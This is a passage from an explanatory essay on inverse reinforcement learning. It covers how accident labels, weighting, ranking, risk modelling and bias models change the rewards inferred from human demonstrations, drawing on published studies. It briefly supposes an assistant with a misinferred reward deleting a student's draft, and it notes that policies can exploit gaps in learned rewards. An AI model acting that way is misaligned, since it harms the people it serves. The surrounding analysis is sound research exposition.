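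Maximum entropy IRL makes the same error with the skateboarder's falls, because it treats chance outcomes as if the person had chosen them. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which this error can make a quick route with a 50% chance of a −100 reward look better than a safe route.

Discarding the two floor clips leaves a six-to-two split between table and shelf, so the gap between their rewards is still 1.10. The floor's reward now depends on whether the floor remains in the sum in the formula's denominator. If it does, each of the eight remaining clips counts as a choice against the floor. Lowering the floor's reward makes those clips more probable, so the estimate of that reward falls without limit. Discarding the floor clips therefore acts as evidence against the floor, even though the remaining clips show no drops.

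A Bayesian learner gets a finite answer, but it comes largely from the prior. If the shelf is fixed at −1.10 and the floor has a normal prior centred on 0, the floor's most probable value is −1.33 when the prior's standard deviation is 1 and −4.82 when it is 10.

If the learner instead removes the floor from the sum, the floor's reward no longer appears in the formula, so the clips don't determine it. A trained network would still output some score for a cup on the floor.

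Whether to keep the floor as an option depends on whether the person considered it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging. Likewise, someone who never thought of putting the cup on the floor should not be counted as having rejected it eight times.

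### Weights, negative examples and rankings

Giving each floor clip a weight of 0.1 leaves a total weight of 0.2 on the floor, compared with 2 on the shelf. The floor then comes out ln(2/0.2), or 2.30, below the shelf. This gap depends only on the logarithm of the weight, so a weight of 0.5 would put the floor 0.69 below the shelf, and 0.01 would put it 4.61 below. If the weight is a detector's estimate of how likely the clip is to be intentional, a detector that assigns a lower probability to an accident makes broken cups look more acceptable.

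A learner that uses the floor clips as negative examples can maximise the log-probability of the eight good clips minus that of the two bad ones. The subtracted part makes the objective grow without limit as the floor becomes less probable, so the learner needs a regulariser to get a finite answer. With the shelf's reward again at −1.10, the floor's reward is −2.39 under the earlier narrow prior and −200 under the wide one, which barely limits it.

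Shiarlis and colleagues' regulariser would not be enough here, because it covers only the weights that come from failures. If each outcome has its own feature, matching the successes means never reaching the floor, and that alone drives the floor's total reward to minus infinity.

Ranking has a similar problem. The shelf clips make four pairs of a success and a failure, and the success is preferred in every pair. In a model like T-REX, where the size of the reward gap determines the probability that a clip is preferred, a larger gap always fits these rankings better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing options with fairly close rewards for this reason. Robometer's progress scores can't grow without limit because they stay between 0 and 1. Neither approach compares the table with the shelf unless someone also ranks clips across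 the two tasks.

### Counting the accidents as attempts

None of these treatments uses the evidence that the floor clips contain about the shelf. The person tried for the shelf four times and for the table six times. If the learner counts choices instead of outcomes, the gap between the two is ln(6/4), or 0.41.

An accident label alone does not give this result, because it doesn't specify the goal. If both floor clips had begun as attempts at the table, the gap would be ln(8/2), or 1.39. If the learner assigns each clip a 0.7 probability of being an attempt at the shelf and 0.3 of being an attempt at the table, the expected counts are 6.6 for the table and 3.4 for the shelf, and the gap is 0.66. A slip term in the likelihood doesn't identify the goal either if it applies only to the drop. The learner has to infer the goal from the movements before the drop, such as the reach upwards.

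The 0.41 is very uncertain because it comes from only ten clips, and its standard error is about 0.65. A thousand clips in the same proportions would reduce the standard error to 0.06, but the treatments would still give different results.

### The bias against difficult goals

Discarding the floor clips removed half the attempts at the shelf and none at the table. That accounts for the whole difference between 0.41 and 1.10.

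Transport economists have a formula for this, because they often work with samples that over-represent some choices. *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples* (Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden, 2006) restates a known result for the noisy-choice formula. If the sample keeps a share k of the occasions when people chose an option, the option's estimated value shifts by ln k. Keeping half of the shelf attempts shifts the shelf's estimated value by ln 0.5, or −0.69.

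For a learner that discards failures, k is the success rate. A goal that people reach nine times in ten loses 0.11, while one they reach one time in ten loses 2.30. A goal they never reach disappears from the data, however often they try. Collecting more recordings does not reduce these losses. *Competency Problems* (2021) similarly proves that, in language datasets, the bias from rejecting some examples stays the same size however many more examples the same procedure collects.

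Bierlaire and colleagues also restate the result that the other parameters remain unbiased, provided that each option has its own constant. A reward learner often has no such constants and describes outcomes by features such as height. It could then wrongly infer a dislike of high places from the missing failures.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, measured the effect in a dataset of solutions to mathematics problems. Its makers had a language model attempt each problem and kept only the correct answers. The hardest level was the largest group in the original problem set, but 51.1% of its problems had no new answer, and it supplied only 10.5% of the samples. Tong and colleagues propose making more attempts at hard problems, until the hard problems have at least as many correct answers as easy ones. Models trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on data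 collected in the usual way.

The pipeline for training software agents in *SWE-Master* (2026) drops failed attempts, then also excludes programming issues that the agent consistently solves or consistently fails to solve. That may suit training a policy, which can learn little from an issue it never solves. But if the aim is to infer what someone wants, the same filter would remove the goals that the person kept failing to reach. Discarding failed attempts also removes the repairs in them, and *Terminal Agents* (2026) warns that agents trained only on successful runs may lack the examples they need to learn to recover.

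A learner with a fixed set of home videos can't collect more attempts, but it can weight each success more heavily. Giving the two shelf successes a weight of 2 restores the ratio of six to four. The weight depends on how many attempts failed, so someone has to count the failures and identify their goals before discarding them.

### Pricing the risk

A gap of 0.41 compares two choices, and trying for the shelf is not the same as having the cup on the shelf. Someone may like the shelf better and still use the table because they are afraid of dropping the cup. If q is the probability of a drop, the value of an attempt is

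$$V(\text{try the shelf}) = (1-q)\,R(\text{shelf}) + q\,R(\text{floor}).$$

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the general form, in which each choice leads to a probability distribution over courses of events and people are more likely to make choices with higher expected reward.

Suppose that the table is worth 0, the floor is worth −3, and the person knows that half of all attempts at the shelf end in a drop. The shelf's reward then follows in three steps:

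1. The ratio of four attempts to six gives V = ln(4/6) = −0.405.
2. Putting in the risk and the floor's value gives −0.405 = 0.5 R(shelf) − 1.5.
3. Adding 1.5 to both sides and doubling gives R(shelf) = 2.19.

The shelf is now a better place for a cup than the table, which reverses the earlier order. The person chooses the table more often only because the shelf is risky.

But if the person believes the risk is 10%, the second step becomes −0.405 = 0.9 R(shelf) − 0.3, and the shelf is worth −0.12. The clips are the same in both cases. Four attempts give little evidence about the true risk and no direct evidence of the person's estimate of it. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes a way to infer people's beliefs about how the world works, but the learner must first observe them on tasks whose rewards it already knows.

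The floor's value of −3 was also an assumption, and the shelf's inferred reward depends heavily on it. The table gives that reward for three assumed floor values.

| Assumed value of the floor | Shelf, if the person expects a 50% risk | Shelf, if the person expects a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.19 | −0.34 |
| −3 | 2.19 | −0.12 |
| −5 | 4.19 | 0.11 |

The recordings give one equation with two unknowns, so they can't determine both rewards, even if the learner knows the risk exactly. Observing the same person in a safer situation would help. Suppose the person switches to a cup with a good handle and knows that the risk has fallen from 50% to 10%. They should now try for the shelf 84% of the time if the floor is worth −3 and the shelf 2.19, but only 52% of the time if the values are −1 and 0.19.

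Infants seem to make a related inference when the consequences of failure vary. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed 32 thirteen-month-olds an animated character that jumped over trenches to reach two goals. The character would jump a shallow trench but not a medium one for one goal, and a medium trench but not a deep one for the other. The jumps were physically identical and always succeeded.

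With the trenches gone, infants looked longer when the character chose the goal for which it had risked less (24.6 seconds versus 21.5), apparently because they expected it to choose the other one. They had already seen a ball fall into each trench and break into more pieces the deeper it fell, so they did not have to infer how bad a fall would be from the character's choices. Ten-month-olds did not consistently infer the character's preference from the risks it took.

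The calculation for the cup also assumes that people weigh risks by expected reward. In the cup-stacking study in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), more participants built a stable tower than an unstable one, although the unstable tower had the higher expected payoff. If the person with the cup is equally cautious and treats a 50% risk as 60%, the shelf is worth 3.49, not 2.19.

Despite these difficulties, weighing the risk is the only treatment here that can distinguish a dislike of the shelf from a fear of dropping the cup. Discarding failed attempts makes this impossible, because every remaining attempt at the shelf succeeds. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how discarding failures can affect a policy. In its example, one action always earns 1, while a gamble sometimes earns 1 but averages −2.5. A third of the runs that earned 1 took the gamble. A policy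 that copies all the runs that earned 1 averages −0.17, and more data would not improve it.

### The assumptions side by side

The last column of the table below covers the case where a detector has also flagged one of the two successful shelf placements by mistake. That error has little effect when accidents are counted as attempts. But if the detector flagged a cup that the person meant to put on the floor, the learner would wrongly record an attempt to put it on the shelf.

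| Treatment | What the label must say | Assumption about accidents | Effect of the false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | Nothing | The person chose every outcome | None |
| Discard | Which clips contain an accident | Accidents are no evidence of what the person wants | The table's lead over the shelf rises from 1.10 to 1.79 |
| Weight of 0.1 | How likely each clip is to be intentional | An accident is a weak vote for its own outcome | The lead rises from 1.10 to 1.70 |
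| Negative examples | Which clips show something to avoid | The person wants the opposite of what happened | At equal weight, the two shelf clips cancel, and without a regulariser the shelf's reward also falls without limit |
| Ranking | Which of two attempts at the same task went worse | Every failure is worse than every success | One good placement ranks below another |
| Count as attempts | That the outcome was unintended, and what the goal was | The person chose the attempt, however it ended | None, if the learner still identifies the shelf as the goal |
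| Price the risk | The same, plus the risk that the person expected | The person weighed the risk and the cost of a drop | If the learner estimates the risk from flags, it rises from 50% to 75%, and the shelf's reward from 2.19 to 7.38 |

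## Systematic errors that accident labels miss

Accident labels don't show what a person believed, including how much risk they expected. A false belief can distort every choice someone makes without causing an accident. How much the labels help depends on whether an error recurs in the same circumstances and whether it ends in a visible failure.

| | Ends in visible failure | Runs smoothly |
|---|---|---|
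| Happens once | A cook fumbles a cup | A cook leaves out an ingredient, and nobody notices |
| Recurs | A man keeps trying to jump a stream that is too wide for him | A cook uses salt for sugar in every cake, or a smoker who wants to quit lights another cigarette |

The rows do not match the distinction between slips and mistakes, because a slip can recur, as when someone reaches for the wrong jar out of habit every morning. A good detector can catch a recurring error if the error has a visible result. It will flag the man every time he falls into the stream, but the flags don't show whether he misjudges the distance or, like the skateboarder, accepts the falls as part of trying.

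Accident labels also reveal too little caution more readily than too much. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) simulates both errors on a grid where a move sometimes carries the agent sideways. An overconfident agent underestimates this risk and takes the shortest path to its reward, which runs right beside a region of penalties. An underconfident agent makes a long detour around penalties that it would probably never have hit. A detector could flag the overconfident agent when it sometimes slides into the penalties, but would find nothing to flag in the detour. Likewise, someone who overestimates the risk of the high shelf enough to use the table every time will never drop a cup, so there will be no flag to correct.

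Reckless behaviour can even help show what a person prefers. *Human irrationality*, by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), gives an example with two rewards and a hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it prefers. An optimistic person risks falling to head for the larger reward. A learner that models the optimism can infer the person's preference from that choice, but discarding every recording with a fall may remove this evidence.

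### Temptation and false beliefs

A learner can account for a smooth error if someone has written that error into its model of behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation, using the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

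Their model keeps the noisy-rationality formula but changes its inputs. It multiplies a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), which is called hyperbolic discounting. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so $100 today is worth more. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so a month ahead the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

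Evans and colleagues apply this to an agent who is walking to lunch. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 afterwards, while a meal at the Vegetarian Cafe is worth 2 and then 8. The agent starts three steps from the donut store and five from the cafe. With k = 1, the two options are worth

$$\text{donut: } \tfrac{10}{4}-\tfrac{8}{5}=0.90, \qquad \text{cafe: } \tfrac{2}{6}+\tfrac{8}{7}=1.48.$$

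The agent therefore sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, two steps from the cafe, the values are

$$\text{donut: } 10-\tfrac{8}{2}=6.00, \qquad \text{cafe: } \tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{8}{3+1}=2.67.$$

A "naive" agent does not foresee this change and ends up eating a donut, while a "sophisticated" agent foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the store. An accident detector would not flag either walk.

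The learner assigns probabilities to combinations of the agent's preferences, beliefs, discount rate k, noise level and type, and updates them after each action. If an agent heads for the cafe and stops for a donut, the learner infers that the agent is either very noisy or naive. If the agent is naive, it must value the cafe more than the donut, but not by enough to resist the donut.

In one test, the agent ate donuts on two outings and went to the cafe on the third, by the longer route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A version that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the trip to the cafe as noise. Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people which the agent preferred, and 54% chose the cafe. This near-even split only weakly supports the model's answer.

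False beliefs make the inference harder. The longer route also passes a noodle shop, so the agent may have gone that way expecting the shop to be open, then settled for the cafe when it was closed. When people did not know what the agent knew, they explained its route by false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than by temptation, and the model ranked the explanations similarly.

These experiments measure whether the model agrees with people's guesses about an imaginary agent, who has no true preferences to check against. The learner can also account for only the errors that its designers included, so a model of temptation will not help if a cook confuses two jars.

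### Separating blind spots from noise

Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, address the confused cook directly. They want to know which errors come from something a person can't perceive and which come from carelessness, poor memory or similar causes. Their Generative Error Model (GEM) describes each recorded action with these variables:

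- **The true state**, a list of features such as which ingredient is at each place in the kitchen.
- **The blind-spot vector b**, with a 1 for each feature that the person can't observe and a 0 for the rest. It stays the same throughout the recordings.
- **The observation o**, which is the true state with the blind-spot features hidden.
- **The implicit state s**, in which the person has filled the gaps with assumptions.
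- **The execution noise η**, the probability that the person takes a random action instead of the best one for the implicit state.
- **The action a** and an **error label e**, which indicates whether the action was unacceptable in the true state.

For a set of recordings D, the model computes

$$P(b,\eta\mid D)\;\propto\; P(b)\,P(\eta)\prod_i \sum_{o^i} P(o^i\mid s^i_{\text{true}},b)\sum_{s^i}P(s^i\mid o^i)\,\pi^*(a^i\mid s^i,\eta),$$

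where π* is the optimal policy with noise added. The sums cover everything the person might have observed and assumed.

Suppose a dish needs only sugar to be complete. The cook can add any of 14 ingredients or serve the dish, and acts at random 20% of the time. If the cook can tell salt from sugar, the probability of adding salt is 0.2/15, or 0.013. If the cook can't tell them apart and guesses each time, it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2/15, or 0.413. Adding salt once multiplies the odds that the cook has this blind spot by 31, while adding sugar once roughly halves them. If the cook adds salt once in ten attempts, the odds fall to 7% of their starting value. If the cook adds it five times in ten, they rise by a factor of nearly a million. Repeated errors count as evidence of a blind spot because the model applies the same blind spots to every action.

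Ramakrishnan and colleagues first tested GEM on a simulated agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but couldn't see colour. After 100 recorded actions, the model assigned 70% probability to the correct set of blind spots. It also estimated that the agent usually treated the object as green. Its noise estimate was much less accurate, at 40% when the true figure was 10%. The noise term was still necessary, because a version with the noise fixed at 1% attributed random actions to extra blind spots when the agent's true noise was 30%.

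They then asked people to study a menu of three dishes for two minutes and make 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen. The recipes called for salt and sugar, but nothing in the kitchen showed which was which. Of the 2,420 recorded actions, 7% were errors caused by confusing the two, and 17% were errors with other causes. GEM found exactly the right blind spots for about 30% of participants, compared with 0.2% for a random guess. The model estimated that people most likely thought the salt's location held sugar.

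GEM takes the error labels as input, but they do not appear in the formula, because the observer already knows the true state, the action and which actions are acceptable. The observer also knows the optimal policy, which is what a reward learner is trying to work out. If the recipe were unknown, a cook who often added salt to a cake might like salty cake. Putting names on the jars and watching again would help, because only a confused cook would change.

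GEM also treats every non-perceptual error as noise. A cook who sees everything correctly but always forgets the same ingredient makes a systematic error, but GEM would attribute it to η. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their noise term mixes causes such as carelessness, limited training and an incorrect model of the world.

### Learning the bias from data

People have too many biases for anyone to model them all, and modeling the wrong one can make the inferred reward less accurate. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. A model of noisy rationality does not specify the direction of that error, so the student might equally have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A model of temptation might infer that the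 student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant with that reward might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias instead. They call the process that turns a reward into behaviour a planner. Theirs is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers carry out an approximate search for good actions. If the true rewards of some tasks are known, the method has two steps:

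1. It adjusts the network until, given the known rewards, it reproduces the person's behaviour on those tasks.
2. It freezes the network and adjusts the reward for a new task until the network reproduces the person's behaviour there.

When the rewards are unknown, the method learns the planner and the rewards together and keeps the planner close to optimal. Both versions assume that the person plans the same way on similar tasks. This is a strong assumption, since people often have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task.

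The simulated demonstrators included naive, sophisticated, overconfident and underconfident agents, and a short-sighted one that could see only nearby rewards. Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this hurt the results far more than learning the bias helped. In these tests, exact planning with a slightly wrong assumption about the bias worked better than learning the planner.

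### What behaviour alone can't settle

A better network would still need known rewards or an assumption about how competent the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward. They represent a person as a planner p and a reward R, which together produce the policy p(R). They show that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

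The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. More recordings don't help, because the argument already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. Suppose someone always puts cups on the shelf. The following explanations all fit:

- The person likes having cups on the shelf and acts sensibly.
- The person hates having cups on the shelf and always chooses the worst action by their own standards.
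- The person wants nothing and acts from habit.
- The person values each movement for its own sake, whatever it leads to.

Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases is long. The account in which they want nothing is about as short as an explanation can be, because it needs little more than a description of what they do. The account with reversed preferences is barely longer than the sensible one, since it only adds a minus sign to both the planner and the reward. An explanation's simplicity depends on the language it is written in, so this part of the argument holds only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable languages.

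They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody can derive from observation. They also point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

Suppose an accident label on a dropped cup means that, by the person's own standards, dropping it was worse than putting it down. This assumption rules out the account in which the person values every movement, because they would then value the drop too. It also rules out the accounts in which they want nothing or in which their preferences are completely reversed, which would make the drop better than the placement.

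An accident flag limits the reward only at the flagged moment. Any reward that makes each flagged action worse than some alternative agrees with the flags, whatever its values elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof still applies to all of these rewards, because a planner that ignores rewards makes each of them compatible with the behaviour. If a person faces 20 unrelated choices between two options, about a million combinations of strict preferences are possible, and flags that settle two of the choices leave 262,144. In practice, preferences are related, so a learner can use a flag on one dropped cup to infer something about other cups, but only if it assumes how the preferences are related.

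The learner could get information about all 20 choices from the labels by treating every unflagged action as correct, but some of that information would be wrong. It would mistake smooth errors for preferences, inferring that the smoker wants to smoke and that the cook wants salt in the cake. If it instead treats the absence of a flag as uninformative, smooth errors remain ambiguous.

Ruling out planners that ignore rewards or seek the worst outcome requires an assumption about the planner. One objection to the theorem is that nobody seriously considers such planners, and noisy rationality excludes them, as does any other reasonable model of behaviour. But any simple model of human behaviour will be at least slightly wrong.

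### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how far the learned reward can be from the true one when the learner's model of behaviour is slightly wrong. In their analysis, the person's true reward R* produces behaviour g(R*). The learner believes that rewards produce behaviour according to a different model f, so it settles on a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate measure the distance between R′ and R* on a scale from 0, where the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders.

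For the usual models, they find that arbitrarily small errors can cause large distances:

- If the learner is slightly wrong about the person's discount rate, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.
- The same is true if it is slightly wrong about how the world responds to actions.
- If the observed policy differs slightly from what the model predicts, noisy rationality can't guarantee any distance below 1.

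A tiny error in the discount factor can matter. Suppose a reward function gives a person 940 for entering a room and takes away 1,000 when they leave a step later. If each step multiplies future rewards by 0.94, the visit is worth 940 − 940 = 0, so the reward function explains why the person is indifferent to the room. If the true factor is 0.95, the same reward function makes each visit worth −10. Multiplying both amounts by 100 would leave the visit worth 0 at a factor of 0.94 but make it worth −1,000 at 0.95.

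By contrast, a wrong β does not change the ranking of policies if people otherwise follow the noisy-choice formula exactly, because the learner still recovers the right reward on a different scale. Accidents at a fixed rate do not follow that formula, so a separate slip term may still be needed. Accident labels are most useful for estimating how often people act at random. They are little help in estimating how patient people are or what they believe about the world, and the inferred reward is very sensitive to both.

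Skalse and Abate prove worst-case results, in which one bad reward is enough to break a guarantee. The room example needs two large reward terms that nearly cancel. A learner that considers only rewards for where a cup ends up would exclude many such cases. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may help, as long as the true reward stays among them. Ordinary cases can still be sensitive. In the shelf example, changing the risk that the person expected from 50% to 10% reversed the order of shelf and table.

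### Training on behaviour with known rewards

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do without an explicit model of behaviour. They collect behaviour from many tasks whose rewards they know, and train a network to predict the reward directly. One part of the network turns a set of recordings τ into a vector that represents the task, and another part uses this vector to predict the reward of any state s. Training minimises the average of

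$$\big(g(s, f(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N)) - R(s)\big)^2,$$

where f is the first part, g the second and R the known reward. The method, SRI, does not conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the known rewards supply the outside information. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, SRI's prediction approaches the average of the rewards that are still possible given the behaviour, weighted by their probabilities. This is the best available estimate, but it can still be poor if the behaviour reveals little.

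The tests of SRI used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or pick up an object and place it at a goal. Some demonstrators always reached for the wrong position, which in the most extreme case was the mirror image of the right one. Others circled a wrong position or only gestured towards the goal. Policies trained on SRI's rewards scored 1 if they reached the goal and 0 if they ended no closer to it than they began.

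With the gestures, which never involved picking anything up, SRI scored 0.82 on the pick-and-place task, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. None of the three imitation methods scored above 0. With the circling demonstrations, SRI scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.78 on pick-and-place. It did substantially better with systematically wrong demonstrations than with very noisy ones, as long as each goal still produced distinctive behaviour. If someone always reaches ten centimetres to the left of the goal, a learner given that offset can recover the goal exactly. Random errors lose information that this kind of correction can't restore.

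SRI also performed almost perfectly on Shah and colleagues' grid tasks, and did at least as well as their known-reward method for every type of demonstrator. This suggests that the earlier disappointing result came largely from the neural planner, not from the idea of learning from known rewards.

The main drawback is the amount of labelled data needed. The best results used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. A simulator can easily supply these 12.8 million labels. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the score with circling demonstrations fell to 0.50 on reaching and 0.02 on pick-and-place. Where the labelled states left gaps, SRI sometimes inferred rewards that a policy could exploit without reaching the goal.

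The new behaviour must also come from the same distribution as the training behaviour. Researchers could collect suitable data by giving people tasks, such as fetching the sugar, and recording what they do. If someone brings salt, researchers can tell from the instruction that this was an error, whereas an accident detector would miss it. But people following instructions in a laboratory may not make the errors they make at home. The smoker's wish to quit would be especially hard to study this way, because an experimenter cannot assign it.

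### Combining imperfect demonstrators

Another approach compares people who make different errors. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume that anyone acts optimally or that errors follow a particular formula. They assume only an upper limit on how much reward each person's errors cost. If d_k records how often person k takes each action in each situation, and ε_k is that person's limit, a reward r remains feasible if

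$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \quad\text{for every } k.$$

The left-hand side is the gap between the most reward anyone could get under r and the reward person k gets. Each new person can only remove reward functions from the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining reward functions can come close to explaining optimal behaviour even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, as long as the demonstrators together cover enough of the task.

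They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcut portals. In one version, each demonstrator knew about a different portal and otherwise walked the long way round. Walking past an unknown portal is a smooth, recurring error that no accident detector would flag. The test measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward. With one demonstrator, the shortfall was 0.39 for the new method and 0.56 for maximum entropy IRL. With 20, it fell to 0.04 for the new method but was still 0.55 for maximum entropy IRL, which gives high rewards to whatever people do often.

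A second test used a small language model and arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators knew how to use one of five tools and used the others wrongly. With all five demonstrators, the inferred scores ranked the correct response above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The improvement depends on people having different gaps in their knowledge. If no demonstrator knew about a particular portal, their behaviour would contain no example of its use. The same problem would arise if everyone underestimated how long a task takes or overestimated the risk of the same shelf.

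The method also depends on the declared limits. Suppose someone puts 80% of cups on the shelf, where each is worth x, and 20% on the table, where each is worth 1 − x. If the shelf is better, the person loses an average of 0.4x − 0.2 per cup by sometimes using the table. With a limit of 0.1 on this loss, x can be at most 0.75. If the true value of x is 0.9 and the person uses the table out of habit, they lose 0.16 on average, so the method excludes the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as settings to tune, starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually. A count of accidents would be a poor guide to the limit, because this person could lose 0.16 on average without ever dropping a cup.
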